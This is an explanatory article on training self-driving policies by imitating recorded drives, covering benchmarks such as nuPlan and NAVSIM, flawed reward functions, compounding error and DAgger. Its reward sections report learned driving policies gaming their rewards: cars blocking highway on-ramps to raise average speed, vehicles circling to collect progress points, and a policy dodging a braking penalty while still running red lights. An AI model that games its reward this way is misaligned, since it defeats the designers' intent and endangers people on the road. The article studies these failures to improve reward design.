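# Imitation learning from driving data: benchmarks, reward specification and safety constraints

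## What is imitation learning from driving data?

Imitation learning from driving data trains a car to drive by having it copy recorded drives. Engineers fit a car with cameras and other sensors, someone drives it, and a neural network learns to predict the driver's next action from the sensor recordings. The idea dates from around 1990. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), imitation learning is still the main source of training signal for end-to-end models, which are single trained systems that turn sensor input into a path for the car.

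### One junction, from log to training example

Suppose a driver is approaching a junction to turn left, and a cyclist is crossing. The driver brakes, lets the cyclist pass, and turns. The car's computer records the sensor data and the car's path in a log.

To make a training example, engineers split the log at one moment into an input and a target output. In the *NAVSIM* (2024) benchmark, the input consists of images from eight cameras, a cloud of distance measurements from lidar (laser ranging), the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation goal ("left", "straight" or "right"). It can also include three earlier frames, half a second apart. The target output is the path the driver took over the next four seconds. The log already contains this path, so nobody has to label it by hand.

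The network that maps the question to an answer is a policy: a rule that takes what the car observes and returns what the car does next. The car under its control is the ego vehicle. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning, much as one would train a network to read handwriting from labelled samples. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the objective as

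$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(o_i;\theta),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation at moment $i$, $a_i$ is the driver's action at that moment, $F$ is the policy, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the driver's. Training goes through the $N$ recorded moments many times and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the sum. Codevilla and colleagues defined an action as a steering angle and an acceleration, and their loss was the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. Many newer policies are planners, which output a path instead, and their loss is often a distance between that path and the driver's.

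Suppose the driver at the junction stopped at the line, 12 metres ahead, but the policy's path continues to 15 metres. The three-metre gap adds to the loss, and the next update shortens the path slightly. The loss has no term for the cyclist, so the gap adds the same amount whether the road is empty or the path would hit the cyclist.

Unlike behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning requires someone to first write a reward function, a rule that gives each step of a drive a number. The sum of these numbers over the drive is the return (many versions count later steps a little less). The policy tries different actions, and training makes those that led to higher returns more likely. At the junction, a crude reward might give one point per metre travelled, minus 1 for harsh braking and minus 100 for a collision. If the car waits for the cyclist and covers 40 metres, the return is 40. If it squeezes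 past, covers 60 metres and brakes hard once, the return is 59, so the second drive ranks higher. Most people would disagree with that ranking, which hints at why rewards for driving are hard to write.

### Scoring the policy: open loop and closed loop

Once the policy has learned, there are two basic ways to test it on the junction.

In open-loop evaluation, the tester feeds the policy recorded frames and compares each plan with what the driver did. The plans don't affect later frames. If the policy plans to roll over the stop line, the next frame still shows the car behind the line, because the human driver stopped there. The usual score is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the driven one.

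In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives a simulated car. The simulator moves the car along the planned path and computes what it would observe from its new position, and the policy uses that observation to plan again. If the car rolls over the line, the policy has to plan its next move from there.

A closed-loop test needs a rule for how other road users move. The nuPlan simulator, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), offers two options. In the first, other road users replay the log, moving exactly as they did when it was recorded. This is realistic until the ego vehicle does something the human driver did not. If it brakes early, for example, a replayed car behind may drive into it. In the second, simulated vehicles react, following the centre of their lane and setting their speed by a standard car-following formula, which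 reduces false collisions. Pedestrians and cyclists replay the log in both cases because the designers found their behaviour too hard to model, so the cyclist at our junction would cross at the same pace whatever the car did.

Camera images are also a problem because a driving log has none from places the car never went. Simulators such as CARLA, which is open-source and renders artificial towns, can produce an image from any position, but these images differ from real camera images.

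NAVSIM combines elements of the two methods. The policy receives real recorded images only at the first frame, then commits to a four-second plan. The simulator runs this plan at ten steps per second against replayed traffic and checks it for things like collisions and progress. A plan that passes safely behind the cyclist can score well even if it takes a different path from the human driver's, whereas displacement error would penalize it. But the policy receives no new images as the plan runs, and the traffic never responds to the car. The four seconds may also cover the braking but end before the turn.

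A good result therefore means something different on each of these tests, and Guan and colleagues advise against mixing them in a single ranking.

### From ALVINN to nuPlan

Histories of the field usually start with ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau explains in *ALVINN* (1989) that collecting enough real road images was impractical, so at first he trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated images, with the correct steering calculated from the road's geometry rather than copied from a human driver. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A hand-programmed system at the same university drove the same course twice as fast, but it had taken many months to develop, while ALVINN had trained in half an hour.

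Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the follow-up, in which the network began learning from a human driver. Someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to match the driver's steering. Afterwards, the network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The paper also records an early case of a network learning the wrong thing. On a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network learned to rely on the ditch more than on the road. When Pomerleau sent the van back the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side.

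In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA repeated the experiment with a modern network, later known as PilotNet. They recorded about 72 hours of ordinary driving and trained the network to turn a camera image into a steering command, minimising the squared difference from the human driver's. They first tested it in a simple closed-loop simulator, which warped recorded video to show roughly what the camera would have seen from the car's new position. On real roads in New Jersey, the network then steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive, leaving a little over a minute of human steering per hour. The 98% figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road into another, so it would not cover our junction.

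Junctions posed a fundamental problem because the view through the windscreen does not show whether the driver intends to go left or right, so two nearly identical images can carry opposite labels. If half the recorded drivers steered left and half steered right by the same angle, the answer with the smallest squared error is to go straight on, which none of them did. ALVINN already had trouble at forks, where the network's output could swing between the two directions. Codevilla and colleagues addressed this by also giving the policy a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", so that $F(o_i;\theta)$ in the formula becomes $F(o_i,c_i;\theta)$. In one of their designs, the command switches between separate output branches of the network. They tested the method in a simulated town and on a one-fifth-scale truck. The left, straight or right goal in today's benchmarks comes from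 this method.

Most public datasets of the next few years were built for other purposes. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) released 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, picked by hand for being interesting and labeled with boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. Its tasks were detecting and tracking those objects. Researchers also used it to test planners, because the data included the ego vehicle's path. There was no official planning score, so groups wrote their own, and these did not always agree.

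nuPlan was the first large real-world dataset built for planning. It contains 1,282 hours of driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, sorted into 73 types of situation, and comes with the simulator described above. The sensor recordings ran to more than 200 terabytes, so Karnchanachari and colleagues released only 128 hours of them. They also left out night driving and heavy rain, which would have made the automatic labels less reliable.

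### Datasets and benchmarks in use

Three more recent resources matter in 2026. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collects rare and awkward situations from the logs of the robotaxi company Waymo. NVIDIA has released a very large set of recordings. *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, the page for a subset with extra labels, gives the size of the full set. Bench2Drive, summarised in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is a set of closed-loop tests in CARLA with its own training data.

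| Name | Size | Sensors | Evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 h | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | Open loop | Caesar and colleagues |
| nuPlan | 1,282 h, of which 128 h with sensor data | Cameras and lidar | Open and closed loop | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
| NAVSIM | 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples, from nuPlan logs | 8 cameras, merged lidar | One 4-second plan against replayed traffic | *NAVSIM* |
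| WOD-E2E | 4,021 segments, about 12 h | 8 cameras | Open loop, with human ratings | Xu and colleagues |
| Bench2Drive | 10,000 clips, 2 million frames | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars (all simulated) | Mainly closed loop | *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* |
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 306,152 clips, 1,700 h | 7 cameras, 1 lidar | Mainly a data release | NVIDIA |

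NVIDIA's dataset is about 300 times the size of nuScenes and covers 25 countries. Its licence lasts twelve months and treats benchmarking results as confidential, which makes the dataset hard to use for a public ranking.

In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 647 papers from nearly 50 countries that had introduced a real-world driving dataset since 2012. Citations go overwhelmingly to a handful of these datasets, chiefly nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and KITTI, a 2012 collection from around Karlsruhe in Germany. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that citations are a rough measure of use, but most published results probably describe driving in a few cities.

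The policy also sometimes copies an automated system rather than a human. nuPlan's designers insisted on manual driving because, they argued, a planner trained on mixed logs might pick up the habits of an older automated system. WOD-E2E contains both human and automated driving. *PAVE* (2025), a dataset of more than 140 hours that labels every frame as human or automated, lists nuScenes among the datasets that mix the two without labels. All of Bench2Drive's training clips come from an expert model driving in simulated towns.

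### Why driving attracts imitation

Driving offers more demonstrations than most skills, because people drive every day and a car with sensors can record them with little extra effort. *CROWD* (2026), which compares collections of road video, lists one European study with more than 88,000 hours from instrumented cars, trucks and two-wheelers. Guan and colleagues say this abundance is why behaviour cloning remains the most scalable form of training. Most of the recorded driving is uneventful, however. When Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's logs for rare and difficult situations, their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of what it found.

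The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a car learns by trial and error and so has to make mistakes. A radio-controlled car from a forerunner of the PilotNet project crashed about every 20 metres in cluttered surroundings, even though it had learned from hours of human driving. Such crashes are tolerable for a toy-sized car in an alley, but not for a full-sized car in traffic. Reinforcement learning for full-sized cars therefore happens mostly in simulation, where the result depends on how well the simulator matches real traffic, whereas logs of human driving already contain real traffic.

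Finally, imitation spares engineers from defining good driving. Traditional planners search for the path with the lowest cost under a hand-written formula, and Karnchanachari and colleagues note how much engineering effort goes into tuning such formulas until the result resembles a human driver. Judging a particular manoeuvre is much easier. For WOD-E2E, expert raters scored three possible paths at a critical moment from 0 to 10. They could do this even for a flock of birds in the road, where a formula based on the time to collision with tracked objects has nothing reliable to measure.

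## Why is a reward for driving hard to specify?

Under the crude reward for the junction, which gives one point per metre and minus 100 for a collision, squeezing past the cyclist earned a higher return than waiting. A designer could add a penalty for passing too close, but would then have to decide how close is too close, whether the limit should grow with speed, and how large the penalty should be relative to progress. The new penalty would also leave a bigger fault, which is that a car can score higher by crashing than by staying parked. On a 1-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 points and loses 100, for a return of 400, while a car that never leaves its parking space gets 0.

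Published rewards often have the same fault. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They reconstructed the full reward for ten of these papers, usually by writing to its designers. They also devised eight checks for reward functions, and most of these checks can be done without a trained policy.

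### Four difficulties

Driving has many goals. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Five years later, the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a similar list. A designer has to turn each goal into a number and then combine the numbers into a single reward.

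Even progress is hard to measure. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most people would much rather have a trip cancelled than be stranded. Obedience to the law is even harder to measure, because penalties include fines, hours in court and sometimes time in prison, and they vary by region. A driver who brakes late can also frighten passengers even when there was never any danger, and a score based only on what physically happened would not reflect that fear.

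Designers usually combine the numbers in a weighted sum, but they have no principled way to weigh a minute's delay against a scratched door. A sum may also be the wrong form. If a good drive is one that arrives without a collision, no amount of extra progress should make up for a crash. Expressing everything in money would remove the need for weights, and some of the prices exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving policy trained on a reward expressed in money.

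People also disagree about what good driving is. Passengers, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators have different interests, and how much each should count depends on the place and the vehicle. One of the 19 papers used a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. Some US states require this of drivers who are not overtaking, so the reward measures obedience to the law there but only encourages a habit elsewhere. Even one passenger may want different things on different days. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses separate rewards for a passenger who is in a hurry, one who wants comfort and one who asks to stop.

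Designers also had no established method for telling a better reward from a worse one. They usually trained a policy, watched it drive, and considered whether the reward might have caused any behaviour they disliked. But watching a car drive badly doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or training failed to find the behaviour with the highest return.

Finally, much of what matters about a drive becomes clear only at its end. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 18,000 in half an hour, and a single reward for arriving gives little information about which ones helped. This tempts designers to add rewards along the way for things that good drivers tend to do, a practice called reward shaping.

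### Eight checks

| Check | What to look for | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for how the car drives instead of what the drive achieves | Fault |
| Preference order | Two drives that people clearly rank one way and the reward ranks the other | Fault |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | Fault |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that raises its return | Fault |
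| Missing attributes | An outcome people care about that has no term in the reward | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | Terms or weights tuned until one particular learner drove well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the reward, the time step, the discount or the conditions that end a drive | Warning |

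### Rewarding habits

Standard textbooks on AI and reinforcement learning advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not a particular way of achieving it. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly went against this advice and another two arguably did. Some rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping far away from other vehicles. Others penalised it for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane, or turning the steering wheel at all. Most of these rewards and penalties encourage sensible driving most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes still applies when a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably at the kerb and the safest thing to do is move over.

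This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Staying near the centre of the lane goes along with good driving when nobody is trying to maximise it, but a policy trained to maximise it may sacrifice other things. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of training many cars to maximise their average speed, a seemingly fair measure of how well traffic is flowing. The cars could block the on-ramps to a highway, presumably because the traffic already on the highway then never has to slow down for anyone joining.

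Real goals can also conflict. A reward for saving fuel discourages accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But people do want to save fuel, and if the weights are right, the penalty for a crash will far exceed the penalty for using more fuel. Trading safety for a more central lane position, however, gains nothing that people wanted.

There is a safe way to shape a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add a term of the form

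$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are best. Here $s$ is the situation before a step and $s'$ the situation after it. $\Phi$ is the designer's score for how promising a situation is, and $\gamma$ is the discount, the factor by which each later step counts for less. If $\gamma$ is 1, the terms cancel when added up over a whole drive, leaving only $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start. As long as $\Phi$ is zero wherever a drive ends, all drives from the same starting point get the same total.

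Suppose $\Phi$ is the number of kilometres covered along the route. The car gains a point for each kilometre it advances and loses a point for each kilometre it goes back. When the drive ends, by arrival or by crash, the car loses all its points. The learner still gets guidance at every step, but a car that crashes after 5 km ends with no points.

Eight of the 13 papers with clear shaping were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied in full. None of the eight separated the shaping from the rest of the reward or argued that it was safe, and only two acknowledged it. One of those two described a car trained for a racing game and reported that it did not take the best racing line, partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

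This is a mild example of a loophole, where unwanted behaviour raises the return. Reinforcement learning has produced much worse ones, including vehicles that circle forever to collect the same progress points. The 19 papers contained no loopholes as blatant as that, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such behaviour and changed the reward.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* first used a reward that penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. A long distance made the car stop too early, but with a shorter one it learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rule. The designers then placed an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever the car had to stop, so that a red light worked like a stationary car ahead.

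### A crash halfway, or a parked car

A simple test of a reward is to choose two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way and check whether the better drive gets the higher return. The test works equally well on other formulas that rank drives, such as benchmark scores.

Knox and colleagues compared the return for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the return for a car that stays safely parked. They could calculate both for nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth paper's task, collisions appeared to be impossible). In seven of the nine, the drive that crashed had the higher return. The table gives their results for six of the nine, including the two in which it did not.

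| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a target speed, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

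The reward in the first row comes from the paper that introduced CARLA. It gave one point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 points for a crash that destroyed the car, which equals the points for about a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. In practice, a car that crashes loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the trip. The roundabout reward subtracted 10 points for a collision, as many as the car earned in a fifth of a second at its best speed. The parked car in the fourth row does so badly because it receives a penalty at every step for not moving at its target speed.

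To calculate these returns, Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route where a paper gave no length, and they ignored discounting, although nearly all of the papers used it in training. One of the seven failures was the racing game, where real-world safety is not a concern. Excluding it, the count is six out of eight.

Under these seven rewards, setting off scores better than staying parked no matter how likely a crash is, even in a snowstorm. This does not mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose, since arriving always had the highest return.

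### How many crashes are acceptable?

The two remaining rewards put the parked car above the crash, which leaves the question of how far above. To find out, suppose that a share $p$ of trips arrive and the rest end in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same average return when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the return of each drive. Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at this break-even point:

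$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{arrive}) - G(\text{parked})}$$

The distance per crash also includes the half trip driven before the crash. For a trip of length $L$, the break-even distance per crash is therefore $L\,(p/(1-p) + 0.5)$. A policy scores better by driving than by staying parked only if it drives further than this between crashes.

A reward for a 10 km trip might give 1 per kilometre, 5 for arriving and $-C$ for a crash. A completed trip then earns 15, a crash halfway earns $5 - C$, and staying parked earns 0. With $C = 100$, driving earns the same on average as staying parked if the car completes 95/15, or about 6.3, trips per crash. Including the 5 km driven before the crash, that is one crash about every 68 km.

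With a crash penalty $C$ of 100 and a reward of 1 point per kilometre, the break-even point is one crash every 68 km, and a human driver who crashed that often would soon lose their licence. Raising $C$ to 1,000 moves the break-even point only to 668 km. To reach one crash per 500,000 km, $C$ has to be about 750,000. If each point is worth a dollar, that penalty is only about a fifteenth of the official value of preventing a death.

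The published rewards were much more lenient. The junction reward breaks even at about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 km. The reward for driving through a crowd breaks even at about 25 successful trips, but each trip is only 40 metres long, so this amounts to one crash every 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints a return of −515.71 for this crash. The formula gives −2,342, and the final result of 1.02 km follows from that figure.)

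Knox and colleagues compared the rewards with an estimated crash rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Even under the strictest, the crowd reward, driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would score higher than not driving. The comparison is a little unfair because police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator would count, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

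### Would a large penalty stop the car from moving?

One objection is that a realistic crash penalty would teach the car to stay parked. Early in training, a policy crashes constantly. If each crash carries a penalty of 750,000 points, the policy will soon learn not to move, and it will then gather no experience from which it could improve. On this view, designers choose low penalties to make learning possible, and the penalties are weak evidence of how much risk they would accept on a real road.

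The break-even calculation supports this worry, because it also shows how rarely a learner must crash before driving earns a better return than parking. With $C = 100$, a policy that crashes every 50 km gets a better return by parking. With $C = 750{,}000$, a policy that crashes every 400,000 km also does better by parking, even though it may drive very well.

Knox and colleagues reply that a reward describes the task, and the task stays the same however well the learner drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, which imitation could supply, or phasing the penalty in. In the 10 km example, $C$ could start at 20, which puts the break-even point at 15 km per crash, and rise to its true value as the driving improves. Because the lower penalty is temporary, the final reward still ranks drives as the designer intended.

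This seems right in principle, but they did not test it and list it as future work. If the policy has not reached 500,000 km per crash by the end of training, the full penalty will push it back towards parking. Parking may be the right behaviour for a car that is not yet safe enough, but it does not help make the car safer.

In experiments, some rewards have produced policies that barely move. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared its own reward with 14 existing ones in a CARLA town. Two policies trained with only a collision penalty averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, completed about 1% of their routes and had a success rate of zero. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) retested one of these two methods with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles added to the traffic, and got almost the same result (0.45 km/h, 1% completion and no successes). A reward called LORD, which penalises scenes that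 resemble a written description of danger, also produced a near-stationary car in both studies. A variant of LORD with an added speed term averaged 18.9 km/h in *DriveMind* and succeeded 67% of the time.

These results support the objection less than they first appear to. When the reward consists only of a collision penalty, the highest possible return is zero, and a parked car achieves it. Training has therefore found an optimal policy, and the fault lies in the reward, which gives the car no reason to move. A fairer test needs a reward that encourages progress and penalises crashes. The ASAP-RL reward does both, and also encourages overtaking and reaching the destination. In Wasif and colleagues' experiment, its policy still averaged only 1.25 km/h, so a car can barely move even when the reward encourages progress.

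In *DriveVLM-RL*, a policy trained on a hand-tuned sum of terms for speed, collisions, lane-keeping and smooth steering had the opposite problem. It averaged 24 km/h but had one collision for every two routes. Neither study varied the size of the collision penalty alone, so they do not show how large it can get before a car stalls.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all described some version of the same process. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until the driving was satisfactory.

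*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a recent example of a reward that needed revision. The designers first rewarded the car for every second it kept moving. It learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously, so they rewarded high speed instead. The car also kept switching between two safe lanes, so they added a reward for staying in the rightmost one.

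Each of these changes is reasonable on its own, but the designer is changing the definition of good driving to suit one learner in one setting. The reward may work less well with a different algorithm, longer training or another town. Comparisons between algorithms will also tend to favour the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues make two exceptions. Designers may tune a shaping term if they keep it separate from the true reward, and they may revise the true reward if watching the car has changed their minds about what good driving is.

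*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured some of the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. The experiments used a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Rewards that worked well with one algorithm or learning rate could work badly with another, and the rankings of rewards under different settings were largely unrelated.

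They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could, choosing their own reward and algorithm. Of these, 68% wrote a reward overfitted to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote one whose best policy did not do the task as intended. A common mistake was to score each step by how good it seemed on its own, although the algorithm maximises the sum over all steps. The study did not involve driving, but experts would probably not do better on driving, which has many more goals.

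A designer who sets the reward by trial and error can also miss outcomes they aren't watching for. A reward with no term for comfort gives a smooth ride and a jerky one the same score. The opposite mistake is to count something twice, for example by penalising both collisions and the repair costs they cause. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) found that the choice of terms also affects which information a policy uses. The study trained the same network on the same data with three different rewards. The network gave more weight to the planned route when the reward had more to do with navigation, with a twofold difference between two of the rewards.

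Papers often do not describe a reward fully enough for other researchers to check it. Only one of the ten papers gave the reward, the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. The length of a time step matters, for example, because one point per step adds up to 600 points a minute if a step lasts a tenth of a second, but only 30 if it lasts two seconds.

### Driving rewards since 2020

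The newest of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues examined dates from 2020, and nobody seems to have repeated their crash and risk calculations on a later set. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) comes closest. It sorts reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers it reviewed added the terms together. Nine left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. Some of the progress terms rewarded speed even if the car was heading away from its destination. At least seven of the reviewed papers were also among Knox and colleagues' 19, so the review is only partly independent evidence.

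Abouelazm and colleagues suggest ordered rules as an alternative to weights. They found no framework for validating a driving reward apart from the eight checks, which they consider difficult to apply. For example, searching by hand for every behaviour that a reward might accidentally encourage is impractical in a task as complex as driving.

However, the crash and risk tests are easy to run on some newer rewards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains simulated cars with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. A collision does not end the drive, so a car that hits something once and still arrives gets 0.25, while a parked car gets 0. If collisions did end the drive, a car that arrived three times for every four crashes would do as well as a parked car.

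*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) uses a collision penalty that grows with speed and is multiplied by a random weight between 0 and 1. At the maximum weight, a collision with another vehicle at 36 km/h subtracts 2 points. The car gets 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, so after nine waypoints it can have that collision and still score higher than a car that stayed parked.

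## Why does copying human drivers go wrong?

Copying human drivers avoids having to write a reward, but it only teaches a policy what people did in the situations they encountered. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb or come close to a crash, so their logs contain few examples of how to recover. Once the policy is driving, its own mistakes lead it into situations the human drivers never faced. Researchers call this difference between training and driving situations distribution shift, and it causes most of the failures in this section.

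### Small errors add up

A policy that copies human drivers can suffer from compounding error. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the right, and the car ends up 20 centimetres closer to the kerb than any driver in the log. The policy has no examples of driving from there, so its next action is likely to be a bit worse, which takes the car even further from the situations in the log.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard estimate of how bad it can get. A drive consists of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. The chance of at least one error during the drive is then at most $\varepsilon T$. In the worst case, the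 error comes right at the start and the car never recovers, so all $T$ decisions are bad. Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert. If the car could instead recover from each error almost immediately, an error would cost about 1 instead of $T$, and the extra cost would be only about $\varepsilon T$.

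At ten decisions a second, 300 decisions take half a minute. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the extra cost is up to 9 without recovery and about 0.03 with it. The chance of an error is 3% in both cases, but an error can affect the whole half-minute without recovery and only a tenth of a second with it. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the figure without recovery and doubles the figure with it.

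The figure of 9 is a worst case. Some problems reach the bound, but small errors are easier to recover from on an ordinary road, since a car 20 centimetres off its usual line is still in its lane and human drivers make small corrections all the time.

Compounding error still affects recent planners. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained several planners on nuPlan and tested them throughout training. Open-loop accuracy improved steadily, while closed-loop scores fluctuated and often peaked early. Copies of a planner that differed only in their random initialization had nearly the same open-loop error but failed in different situations. Alternating between two such copies during a drive improved the closed-loop score. One plausible reason is that a single copy keeps repeating its own kind of error, and switching to the other copy interrupts that error before it builds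 up.

### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. An expert drives, and a policy learns from the log.
2. The policy drives, and the computer records the situations it gets into. (In early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions.)
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
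4. The engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in testing.

The third step needs an expert because the original log doesn't show what to do in these situations. If the policy has drifted half a metre towards the kerb, the expert has to say how far to turn the wheel from there.

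With enough rounds, DAgger's extra cost is at most about $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. $u$ is small on a wide, empty road, but it can be as large as $T$ on a cliff road, where one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive. In that case the guarantee is no better than before. Also, $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in the situations the policy itself gets into, which are probably harder than the expert's, so 0.03 is an optimistic figure for DAgger.

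Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that karts can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to copy it from small images of the game. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

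In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

DAgger is harder to use on a real car. In the second step, a half-trained policy must be allowed to drive into trouble, and in the third, a person must judge the right steering angle without feeling the car respond. Both steps are easier in a simulator, where a program can drive and supply the labels.

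### Does behaviour cloning really get worse with distance?

Many researchers have concluded from the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound that behaviour cloning is fundamentally worse than methods like DAgger on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of this gap comes from how the older analysis counts errors. That analysis measures error one decision at a time and assumes that each error ruins the rest of the drive. They instead ask whether the policy and the expert disagree at any point in a whole drive.

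They consider a policy trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. With probability $1-\delta$, the policy falls short of the expert by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and $R$ is the largest total reward a drive can earn. The length of the drive doesn't appear. If every decision can earn up to 1 point, then $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, as it does for DAgger when recovery is easy. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as they made the task longer.

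The result depends on strong assumptions. One of the available policies must match the expert exactly, which is impossible if, say, the driver pulled over for a siren and the car has no microphone. The same network must also make every decision, as is normal in driving. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, which human drivers don't do. For experts whose behaviour varies, Foster and colleagues show that the number of drives needed can again grow with the square of their length.

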